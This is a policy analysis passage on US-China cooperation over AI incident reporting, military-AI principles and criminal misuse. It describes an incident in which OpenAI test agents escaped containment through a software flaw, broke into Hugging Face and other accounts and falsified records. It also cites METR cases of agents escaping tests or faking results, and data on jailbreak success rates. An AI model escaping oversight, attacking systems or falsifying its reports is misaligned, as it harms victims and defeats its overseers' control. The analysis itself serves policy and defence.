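| Field | What to share | Reveals capabilities? | Opens weaknesses? | Hugging Face example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Start, discovery and end | Slightly, as it shows how fast the system works | No | Attack began on 11 July |
| Type of system | Kind of system, and whether it is public | Yes, if it describes an unreleased model | Rarely | AI agents in a company's internal test |
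| Effect | Systems, data and countries affected | Somewhat | Yes, if the victim is still exposed | Some internal data and passwords at one US company |
| Containment | Whether the activity has stopped | No | Yes, if it hasn't | Intruder removed |
| Cause | Accident, misuse or unknown, and whether anyone ordered it | Yes, if detailed | Yes, if detailed | Agents escaped from a test and nobody told them to attack |
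| Remedy | What others should do to protect themselves | Rarely | Yes, until a repair exists | Users should replace their access keys |

Reporting the type of system involved in an incident could reveal commercial secrets. *Incident reporting*, a proposal for a voluntary US-China system, would have each side send a summary within 48 hours, including a model card, which is a developer's description of what a model is and can do. The card for a public model would reveal no secrets. But the card for an unreleased model, like the prototype that took part in the July attack, would give a rival early information about the next generation of models. Describing it only as "an unreleased model in internal testing" would give the target the information it needs. METR's report suggests that an account can leave out such details and still be useful. OpenAI withheld some figures and some of the agents'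 reasoning to protect its intellectual property, and METR could still explain what the agents had done and why.

A report that explains an incident's cause in too much detail could also help attackers. The OECD form has an optional field for the steps to reproduce an incident, which the two governments should omit. They should also leave out unpatched software flaws, such as the one OpenAI's agents used in their escape. Chinese firms running the same software would then stay exposed for a while, but OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker, which can send a patch to all its customers at once.

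American regulators need a much fuller report than Beijing does. Arnold and Llerena want developers to explain how hard the test environment was to escape, how long they took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require them to report any known weakness or failed safeguard. These facts help a regulator decide whether a company is careless, but they also show a rival where to attack the company. Washington would therefore have to write a shorter version for Beijing and have someone with technical knowledge check it for sensitive details.

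### What Washington could have told Beijing, and when

The Hugging Face break-in involved two American companies, so the US government had little reason to send China an urgent warning. It still shows how quickly the facts about an incident can become available.

| Date in 2026 | What Washington could have learned | What it could then have told Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | The effects, and that Hugging Face had removed the intruder, but not whose agents they were | An AI-driven break-in has ended, its source is unknown, and users should replace their access keys |
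| 21 July | The agents came from an OpenAI test | The break-in was an accident, and nobody ordered it |
| 28 July | The agents had also entered a few accounts on other services | A direct warning, if any of the owners were Chinese |
| 26 August | The number of agents, their likely motive and the falsified records | A fuller and corrected account |

The companies and METR published the facts on these dates. Officials could have known earlier, since Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement by 16 July.

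The delay would have mattered much more if the target had been Chinese. China's rules would have required the victim of a serious break-in to tell the authorities within hours of finding it. If the victim had found it on 13 July, Beijing would have spent eight days guessing who was responsible before OpenAI publicly identified its agents. Fast reporting by victims in China and slow reporting by developers in America are a bad combination, because the Chinese government would learn of an attack well before it learned that the attack was an accident.

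American deadlines would shorten this wait only if they were strict. If OpenAI had recognised its agents on 13 July and each rule had applied, its report would have been due by 16 July under the FRONTIER Act, by 20 July under the AI Incident Reporting Act and by 28 July under California's law. Officials would then have needed more time to prepare a version for Beijing. An attack still in progress would need a faster route, such as a crisis line.

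Incidents with foreign victims can take far longer than eight days to be disclosed. Mission Local, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May and that this became public only months later. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst ones.

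### The comparison with aviation

Aviation is the usual model for learning from near misses. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but that airline had shared the warning only internally. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report such events in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. This protection doesn't extend to accidents or crimes.

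Parts of aviation's incident reporting system would work for AI. Near misses are worth collecting, and people report more when the body that receives the report can't punish them. But anonymity is much harder for AI developers. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, whereas so few companies build frontier models that a few details about an incident are often enough to identify the developer. The United States and China also have no neutral body like NASA that both would trust with their secrets. And while a pilot loses nothing by warning other airlines about a dangerous mountain, a report on why an AI agent failed may help a rival build a better one.

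The largest difference is intent. NASA's system deals with honest mistakes. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign network, the two governments may disagree about whether it was a mistake, and a confidential form can't show whether the sender is telling the truth.

Immunity is also harder to promise. A company that admits an incident may face lawsuits and investigations. California's attorney general, for example, announced an investigation into OpenAI after the break-in. The AI Incident Reporting Act would bar courts from using a developer's report as evidence against it, and governments from using the report to regulate it, but the developer could still be liable based on other evidence. This compromise is reasonable inside the United States, but the act wouldn't bind a Chinese court. A Chinese company harmed by an incident could try to use a report from Washington in a claim at home. The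 two governments could reduce this risk by leaving the developer's name out of early reports and agreeing not to pass the reports on to litigants, though the victim might learn the name anyway.

### When one side reports less

Each government will worry that it is giving more than it gets. If each country had 20 reportable incidents a year, but Washington reported ten and Beijing two, Washington couldn't tell from those numbers alone whether China was hiding incidents, failing to notice them or having fewer. China might even look safer because it reported less. Companies face the same problem at home, where Arnold and Llerena expect those that volunteer information to attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

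A better check is to compare the reports with incidents that the receiving country discovered itself. If American companies had traced eight intrusions to AI agents from Chinese laboratories and Beijing had reported two of them, Washington could estimate that Beijing was reporting about a quarter of such incidents. That estimate would probably be too high, because a government has the most reason to report incidents it expects the other side to discover anyway.

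Some of the imbalance would exist even if both sides reported honestly. American companies run many of their best models on their own computers, where they can see what users do with them. Chinese developers mostly release open-weight models and, as Lee and Hedlin note, see much less of this. If someone in a third country ran a Chinese model and its agents broke into an American network, the developer might have nothing to report. The two governments could allow for this by limiting the duty to report to incidents involving agents that a company in their own country was running at the time.

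A count of reports would overstate what the United States loses from an imbalance, because journalists, outside researchers and the companies themselves already publish a good deal about American incidents. Every fact in the Hugging Face example above was public by the end of August. An official report that repeats public facts gives away almost nothing, though it can still help by arriving sooner or by confirming that nobody ordered the attack. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends regular meetings with a narrow scope, modeled on existing US-China talks about military safety at sea. At such meetings, each side could ask about incidents it had noticed but the other hadn't reported.

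## Baseline safety principles for high-risk uses

Baseline safety principles, Xiao's second topic, are promises governments make before something goes wrong, while incident reports help afterward. A principle such as "a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons" can be stated in one sentence and gives neither government the right to inspect the other.

A technical standard is far more detailed, because engineers build and test systems against it. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute published one in January 2026 that sets out 13 principles and requirements for protecting AI systems, from first design to end of life, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026). A verified limit lets the other side check compliance. New START, a US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 and provided for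 up to 18 inspections a year. A treaty binds states under international law even if no one can verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, does not provide for inspections.

Xiao's March essay didn't define "high-risk uses", and countries draw the line in different places. According to a commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, South Korea's AI law focuses on where people use AI, such as in hospitals or hiring, the American debate on how powerful a model is, and China's newest guidance on what an AI system does. For preventing miscalculation, the use matters more than the model's power. Using an old, simple program to warn of incoming missiles is high-risk, while using a frontier model to draft speeches usually isn't. A reasonable test is whether an error could kill many people or look like an attack before anyone could correct it. Nuclear command,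 military strikes, cyber operations and the control of power grids meet this test. Hiring doesn't, although it may deserve strict domestic rules.

### What both governments have endorsed

The two governments' shared statements on AI have moved closer to military matters over time, but the most recent one is the worst documented. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They said that developers of such models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including testing, but left each country to choose its own approach.

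In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that China had co-sponsored. The resolution called on states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. It wasn't binding, and it left out military uses, which are the most likely to start a war.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi addressed one high-risk use by stating that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), an NPR report. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, not the policy. Each side had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's.

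This is parallel restraint, which is more durable than a bargain in one respect, because cheating by one side gives the other no reason to abandon its own restraint. A US president who doesn't want a computer to start a nuclear war still won't want that after learning that China has handed the decision to one. The drawback is that, on this account, the announcement didn't change what either government was doing.

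The American record fits the account fairly well. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review had already promised to keep a human in the loop. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment, and China did so six months later. If Beijing already followed the policy, which seems likely, it had been withholding only a public commitment. It apparently thought such a commitment would matter, either to Washington or as a limit on its own later choices.

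### The understanding of November 2026

Bessent's description of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen is much less exact. In one CNBC interview, quoted by The Straits Times, he described it in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. The first version could cover a decision to move one drone, while the other two could exclude most of what armed forces do on an ordinary day.

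As of early December 2026, no known joint text settles which version is right. Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting doesn't mention military use of AI. UDN lists foreign, finance and trade officials among those at the talks, but nobody from either defence ministry. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal limits on AI. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, on the Hong Kong news site HK01). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

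Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately. On 24 September Jiang Bin, a spokesperson for China's defence ministry, had said that people must lead military uses of AI and that weapons must always remain under human control. Xi and Trump could easily have agreed on something similar. But Jiang was answering a question about the American military's heavy use of AI, not announcing an agreement, and requiring human control of weapons at all times goes further than Bessent's version, which was about major operations.

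The understanding also had to fit Trump's wish to avoid limits. Before the September summit, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). *Bessent* (Frudd, The Epoch Times, 2026) reported that by 20 November he was talking about "joint guardrails". A principle that describes what both militaries think they already do fits both statements.

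### What each country asks of its developers

Companies build most frontier models, so governments have to apply principles about testing or safe design to them through domestic rules. China's broadest guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which follows versions from 2024 and 2025. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published it on 14 September 2026 under the internet regulator's direction, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, had already seen growing concern in the committee's work about abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI.

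Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that in the new version the committee also discusses self-improving AI systems and asks developers to check safety during training. OhmyNews reports that the framework has five grades of risk and recommends human approval before an AI agent takes a high-risk action. This advice is not legally binding.

China's binding rules on public AI services, the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, are narrower. Zhao explains that some services need a security assessment and an official filing before launch, and that regulators can inspect how a company handled its training data. The rules don't provide for an independent evaluator to work inside the laboratory on an ongoing basis, an arrangement Amodei has proposed for American companies.

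Washington relies on voluntary commitments, set out in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start before they have standards to audit against.

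| | Framework 3.0 | Chinese rules on public AI services | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | No | Yes | No |
| Who it applies to | AI developers and users in general | Providers of generative AI to the public in mainland China | Companies that have made the commitments |
| Main demand | Manage risks throughout a system's life, including training | Security assessment and filing for some services before launch | Safety teams and outside auditors |
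| Who checks | Mostly the companies themselves | Government regulators | Auditors that the companies hire |

The table makes American oversight look weaker than it can be in practice. MacCarthy and Schonander describe how, in June, the US government used an export control order to restrict foreign access to two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic withdrew the publicly available one. Washington later lifted the restriction on that model. The US government can stop a release when it is worried enough, but the companies had no published safety rule from which they could predict when it would.

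Both countries expect someone to check powerful models for dangerous abilities before companies release them. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that the Shanghai AI Lab, working with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, requires tests for extreme risks before release, and that TC260's standards take a similar approach. Pre-release testing is the clearest candidate for a shared principle about developers.

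The overlap is only partial because the Chinese framework also treats many other things as safety risks. According to OhmyNews, these include illegal content that threatens the state's ideology and foreign export controls that cut off supplies. An American negotiator could accept a principle on testing for biological weapons, but would be unlikely to agree that US chip controls are an AI safety risk.

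### The plan to compare tests before release

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects would also cover ways to keep human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He didn't say who would take part or how much detail they would share. In Caixin, Abiri argues that the next topic after incident reporting should be what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

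MacCarthy and Schonander propose that US and Chinese technical experts compare how they test for cyber and weapons risks and how they keep models inside safe environments. Each side would choose what to share and adopt what it found useful, without trading concessions. As with the nuclear statement, a government that learned a better way to test would have its own reasons to use it.

The exchange should cover risks that arise before a model is released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped while OpenAI was testing them, so a rule that developers must test models before release would not have stopped them. The two sides would also need to compare how they contain a model during tests and which checks it must pass before the company's own staff use it.

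Developers can't recall an open-weight model if it turns out to be dangerous, so testers should also try it with the safeguards removed. This would affect Chinese developers most, and Beijing might suspect that the United States was trying to slow them down. Washington could answer that suspicion more easily if it asked the same of American open-weight models.

### How the wording can hide disagreement

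Xi has called for "human control" of AI at the White House and in Shenzhen. The phrase can mean that a person approves each action, that a person watches and can step in, or only that a person set the goals and limits at the start. Armed forces use all three today, and they differ greatly in how much a machine can do before anyone notices a mistake.

The phrase "secure and controllable" is ambiguous in another way. It translates *anquan kekong*, which Xinhua lists among the guiding ideas of Framework 3.0. Guo Jiakun said in September that China wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). American engineers would probably take "controllable" to mean that a system follows instructions and that its operators can shut it down. In Chinese technology policy, the phrase has also meant not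 depending on foreign suppliers. Chinese banking regulators used it that way in 2014, and American companies complained that the rules favoured Chinese products. If both presidents promised "secure and controllable" AI, Beijing could later argue that US chip controls broke the promise.

The terms "human control" and "major military operation" could both fail in the same situation. Suppose the US and Chinese navies send armed drone boats to patrol around a disputed reef. An American commander marks out a zone, describes what counts as hostile, and authorises an AI system to fire for the next twelve hours on any uncrewed boat that fits the description. Nobody looks at individual targets. A Chinese officer has to approve every shot, but the AI system proposes 120 targets in ten minutes. The officer has five seconds for each and approves nearly all of them.

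Both governments could say that a human was in control. Washington could argue that its commander had time to think and made the important decision, while the Chinese officer just pressed a button. Beijing could argue that its officer approved every shot, while the American commander was asleep when the shooting began. Both arguments have some merit. Both governments could also say that the understanding doesn't apply because sinking uncrewed boats isn't a major military operation. If each side's drones then fired back at the other's, dozens of small clashes could grow into a battle that nobody had decided to start.

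Earlier official positions leave room for both readings. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't require approval of each shot. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that few real weapons would fit. Its criteria included having no human control throughout a task and no way to stop the weapon.

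Both militaries also have reasons to give machines more to do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its opponents. If there are no clear limits on which decisions belong to people, he expects commanders under pressure to rely on the machine's advice. The Chinese officer in the example is in that position. On the American side, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (now titled Secretary of War) announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd reports.

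A vague principle can cause a miscalculation if each government thinks the other has promised more than it has. Chinese officials who took "any military decisions" literally would see the American patrol as a broken promise, and might wrongly conclude that Washington was preparing for something worse.

More precise wording would help. For example, the two governments could agree that a named officer must see the evidence and approve any attack on a crewed ship or on the other country's territory. They would probably have to exempt defence against incoming missiles, since a ship's crew may have only seconds to respond. One military or the other could object to each such detail, which may be why the presidents avoided definitions. The 2024 statement was easier to agree on because it concerned one kind of weapon and one decision. But it still allows an AI system to warn a president of incoming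 missiles, and that warning could be false.

The governments would also need a name for the technology. China's foreign ministry said on 26 September it respected the American term "super intelligence", but did not adopt it. If a text used only that term, a Chinese commander could think the text covered future machines and not the targeting software already in service.

### Whether principles without checks are empty

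A drone looks the same from a distance whether or not a person approved its last shot, and its operators can turn the approval requirement on or off in a moment. Neither government could therefore tell from outside whether the other was keeping the November understanding. A government that plans to cheat can sign an unverified promise as easily as an honest one, and the record of such promises gives some reason for worry. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it.

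Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to aim for agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious, and would not make even shared norms a goal of the dialogue. They accept that understandings like the one on nuclear weapons might result from it. Their caution makes sense for the first few meetings, but it would leave the presidents' promises as vague as they are now.

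The best argument for an unverified principle is that it can influence the government that adopts it. If a Chinese general proposed letting a computer launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, opponents within the government could cite Xi's words. An American officer could cite a president's words against a similar proposal. Outsiders would rarely learn whether this had worked. The effect would be stronger if governments turned the principle into orders, training or law. In the US Senate, Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgment in military AI, but neither has passed, according to Frudd.

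A public principle also gives the other side grounds for complaint. After a clash at the reef, Beijing could ask which American officer had approved the attack and what that officer had seen. A refusal to answer would not prove a breach, but a prompt and specific answer could make it easier to believe that the clash was an accident. This works only if both governments accept that they made the promise. Both published the Biden-Xi statement, but a Chinese official could still say that Bessent's account of the November understanding was his own. Publishing one agreed sentence would improve the understanding even without inspections.

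Principles about developers are easier to check than principles about weapons. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and see whether it helps with an attack that its developer claims it will refuse. This can show that the safeguards don't work, though not what the developer did before release. Chinese researchers have less access to the strongest American models, which run on company computers and are sometimes open only to approved users. The United States could therefore check such promises more easily than China, and Beijing might ask for published test results in return.

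## Discussing misuse by criminals, terrorists and other third parties

Both governments want developers to test models before release, partly because third parties may misuse them. Preventing misuse by people who serve neither government is probably the clearest interest the two countries share. A gang could use a poorly protected model from either country to attack a hospital in the other. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview by Ryan Hass of Brookings, Kyle Chan argues that preventing such attacks doesn't require broad trust or any compromise on national interests.

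An attack on one country could also hurt the other through trade. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cite two scholars who expect that a cyberattack shutting down much of China's manufacturing would have global effects similar to the COVID pandemic's.

Neither government included misuse in its list of results in September. But on 21 September, the day after the New York talks, Bessent said the next step was to define shared protocols for threats including cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*.

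### Why the least protected model matters most

In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection by American and Chinese members of a Track 2 dialogue, Chan warns that attackers will look for the least restricted AI system in either country, which he calls "safety arbitrage". He proposes common guidelines on what models should refuse to do in cyber, chemical and biological matters.

Suppose attackers can choose among ten equally capable models. Nine refuse 99% of dangerous requests and the tenth refuses 60%. The average refusal rate is about 95%, but attackers will soon find the tenth model, which helps them 40% of the time. Raising the tenth model's refusal rate to 95% would cut that to at most 5%, while raising the other nine to 99.9% would make almost no difference to attackers.

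Real models differ in capability, so attackers have to weigh how willing a model is to help against how useful its help would be. They could also use a model from a third country, but American and Chinese laboratories make the vast majority of top models, so guidelines both countries followed would cover most of the models worth choosing.

### How the two countries' models handle dangerous requests

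In 2025 the gap between the safeguards on Chinese and American models looked very large. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) cites US government research on R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Standard techniques for getting around safeguards drew harmful answers from it 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models.

Chinese researchers have also tested models from both countries. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed 18 models, eight of them Chinese, for seven kinds of risk. The researchers put models in a green zone if ordinary monitoring was enough, a yellow zone if they needed stronger safeguards, and a red zone if work on them should stop. No model reached the red zone, and none reached the yellow zone for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers couldn't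 rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

In one of the biology tests, models had to find mistakes planted in laboratory procedures. Human experts scored 38.4%, OpenAI's o4-mini 45.1% and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 44.6%, while the best Chinese model scored 21.6%. On a second test, about fixing experiments that had gone wrong, DeepSeek's R1-0528 came first among the models with 76.9%, just below the experts' 79.0%. These scores measure knowledge, not whether a model would help an attacker. But safeguards matter more for models with more of this knowledge, so on this evidence the American models needed good safeguards at least as much as the Chinese ones did.

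By mid-2026 the evidence was more mixed. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model that Hugging Face had used to analyse its break-in. Evaluators made 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the evaluators used publicly known tricks to get past its refusals. They also gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw, without stating a malicious purpose, and it refused none of them. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI didn't grade the biology answers for accuracy.

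GLM-5.2 therefore seems to react more to a bad motive than to dangerous work. That is a weak defence against criminals, who can hide their motives, but it also made the model useful to the defenders at Hugging Face.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Z.ai. CAISI tested the American models with all the filters their developers put around them, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may add to its service. The results show what someone who downloads GLM-5.2 would get, but they don't measure how careful each company is.

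In late 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It measured the model's abilities and political censorship, but not how it handled dangerous requests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, found that the newer Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

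However, Kimi K3 was much less skilled than the leading models. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never built an attack that took full control of the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed all 32 in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. The evaluators had switched off the American models' outer filters for these tests, so members of the public would have got less help from those models.

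For now, an attacker who picks a less restricted model gets a somewhat less capable one, but that may not last. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as good at cyber tasks as an American model released in February.

Some other tests make Kimi look safer. Ubicloud, a cloud computing company, found that a Kimi model did about as well as Anthropic's Claude on well-known public safety tests, and that DeepSeek did worse. But Ubicloud warns that developers train their models to do well on such tests. In an August audit of Kimi K3, Anzen Research found that some of the refusals came from the hosting company's filter, which wouldn't protect anyone from a downloaded copy.

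### Biological and chemical weapons

Knight and Singer suggest that the two countries discuss how to look for dangers without sharing what they find. One method is a controlled laboratory study, in which people with different levels of training attempt a task with AI help or with published literature alone. American and Chinese experts could compare how to secure such a laboratory and which harmless experiments can stand in for dangerous ones. They would not reveal how they get the most help out of a model, or what knowledge would make it dangerous.

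Chan would go further and have the two governments exchange examples of prompts and outputs from real attempts at misuse. This is risky when the misuse involves weapons, because a prompt that got past one model's safeguards may get past another's. A government could more safely report that several people with no scientific background sought help obtaining controlled materials and spread their requests over many accounts, and that the developer blocked them by linking the accounts. The other country could then watch for the same pattern without seeing the prompts.

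The two sides could also discuss safeguards outside the models. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings recommends screening people who seek access to advanced tools for making DNA. These checks help even if an attacker has found a model that will answer any question.

### Cybercrime against infrastructure

Attempts at cybercrime are far more common than attempts to build a biological weapon, so the two countries would have more information to exchange. Each may also hold only part of the evidence. If a gang used an American company's model to attack a Chinese power grid, the company might see the requests while the grid's operator saw only the damage, and neither might understand the attack on its own.

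The governments could tell each other what kind of organisation the attackers targeted, which stages of the attack they automated, which network addresses they used and which defences worked. Network addresses are useful only if they are shared quickly, because attackers can change them within hours. The governments should hold back unpatched flaws, details of how a particular hospital or grid is protected, and the signs developers use to recognise attackers.

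### Fraud

Fraud is the easiest of the three to discuss. Fred Teng, head of the America China Public Affairs Institute, says in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) that AI makes fraud "more scalable", and he wants the two countries to share information on cybercrime and deepfakes. Criminal compounds in Southeast Asia already target victims in both countries. The two governments could exchange examples of cloned voices, false identities and common payment patterns. Sharing real examples would do little harm, since police often publish them to warn people. Banks would still need to keep their thresholds for blocking payments secret.

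The governments would also have to protect personal data. If Beijing sent Washington a list of suspected fraudsters, American officials might worry that it included political opponents living abroad. Early exchanges could describe criminal methods without naming people.

Most fraud has little to do with miscalculation between governments, so cooperation on it would mainly give officials practice in working together. A fake video of a president announcing a military attack is an exception. Labels on AI-made content offer limited protection against such a video, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove them (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

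### Repairing open-source software together

The former officials Kimmel polled thought it feasible for the two countries to use new AI models to find and fix security flaws in open-source software. Companies in both countries run much of the same code, so a flaw that an American model finds may also leave a Chinese bank open to attack.

Each country could run its own models on an agreed list of important programs and report any flaws to the programmers who maintain them. The two governments wouldn't have to share their models. MacCarthy and Schonander quote the analyst Paul Triolo's view that it is "politically radioactive" to give Chinese institutions access to the latest American models.

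The two countries would do better to search the same programs for flaws than to divide the list. Either government might be tempted to keep a useful flaw secret for its own spies. It has less to gain from doing so if the other side is searching the same code, because the other side may find the flaw and have it repaired. The arrangement can therefore work with very little trust.

Anyone who learns of a software flaw can exploit it until it is repaired, and Chinese law makes this period harder to manage. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and people may not share undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used program, to its American maintainers. The ministry then suspended a security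 partnership with the business for six months because it hadn't told the ministry promptly. American officials have a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work.

A software flaw remains dangerous after its repair is published. In the Chrome test described above, the strongest models built a full attack for about half of the flaws when given both the flawed software and the repair. A criminal with a similar model could study a new repair and attack anyone who hadn't yet installed it. The maintainers could tell both governments the date of an important repair in advance, without describing the flaw, so that hospitals and power companies have staff ready to install it.

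### The 2015 agreement on commercial cyber theft

The two countries have already tried to separate one kind of hacking from the rest. When Xi visited Washington in September 2015, he and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". American officials had threatened sanctions in the weeks before the visit. The agreement left both countries free to spy for national security, which neither wanted to give up.

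At first the agreement seemed to work. In June 2016 the US security company FireEye published a study of 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of links to China. The number of break-ins had fallen from about 60 a month to fewer than ten. However, the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye thought that Chinese military reforms and US criminal charges had contributed. FireEye could count only the break-ins it knew about, so part of the fall may have come from hackers becoming harder to detect.

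By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken its promise. That December, US prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long campaign of theft from technology companies and other targets. According to the indictment, they worked for a private company in Tianjin and acted in association with the local bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation.

To prove a violation, Washington had to show who had broken in, that the Chinese government had ordered or knowingly supported it, and that the purpose was commercial. Purpose was the hardest to prove because a stolen jet engine design, for example, could help both China's air force and a Chinese manufacturer. The break-in would look the same whichever purpose it served, and the evidence of that purpose would be in Chinese government files. Kimmel calls the agreement unenforceable because neither country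 trusts the other to judge intent.

An agreement on AI misuse would be easier to apply if it referred to acts and effects. For example, each government could promise to shut down a server in its territory when the other reports that the server is attacking a hospital, or to explain within 24 hours why it hasn't. Both sides could then see whether the promise had been kept, without having to agree on who was behind the attack or why.

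### When the suspect may work for one of the governments

The 2018 indictment shows how hard it can be to tell a private hacker from a state one, and AI misuse has raised the same problem. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. If Washington had given Beijing a full account of the group's methods under an agreement on criminal misuse, it might have told the attackers how Anthropic caught them.

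Some American analysts consider the Chinese state a bigger danger than criminals or terrorists. The US think tank CNAS (2026) traces the most significant risks from Chinese AI to the political system that builds and uses it. An exchange limited to criminals and terrorists would leave out what these analysts see as the main threat, but it could still reduce the smaller threat from those groups.

The two sides might not agree on who counts as a non-state actor. In *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("The Misuse of AI by Non-State Actors and Its Impact on International Security", 2026), a collection from Xiao's centre at Tsinghua, Li Qiang uses the term in its broadest sense, to cover companies, universities and non-governmental organisations as well as terrorists. The dangers Li lists include attempts to split the country. An American official who accepted this definition could face requests for information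 about Taiwanese or Tibetan activists. Washington might want to count distillation by Chinese companies as misuse. Agreeing on a short list of acts, such as attacks on hospitals or attempts to make a pathogen, would avoid both problems.

When a suspect may work for the other government, officials could send only what victims need to protect themselves and leave out how they detected the attack. They could also ask the other side to stop the activity without saying who they think is responsible. A quick response could mean either that the police were efficient or that the government called off its own hackers. But if Beijing acted on nine requests about fraud gangs and ignored every request about one hacking group, Washington would have some reason to suspect that the group had government ties.

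A real third party could also try to make the two governments blame each other. In the same collection, Lu Chuanying worries that such groups will stage false-flag attacks, exploiting the difficulty of tracing what AI models produce. This gives both governments a reason to compare evidence even when each suspects the other. But the more often they accept that criminals were responsible, the easier it becomes for either to blame criminals for its own operations.

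### Open-weight models

People can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer can't monitor how they use their copies or take them back. Tse and colleagues add that one person who removes the safeguards can pass the altered copy to many others. Even if the developer publishes an improved version, people can keep using the old one.

The size of the largest open-weight models gives some protection against misuse, because running them takes expensive computers and skilled staff. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced attackers to pose most of the risk from these models. Such attackers might rent the computers, though, which is one reason Xiao suggests controls by cloud companies.

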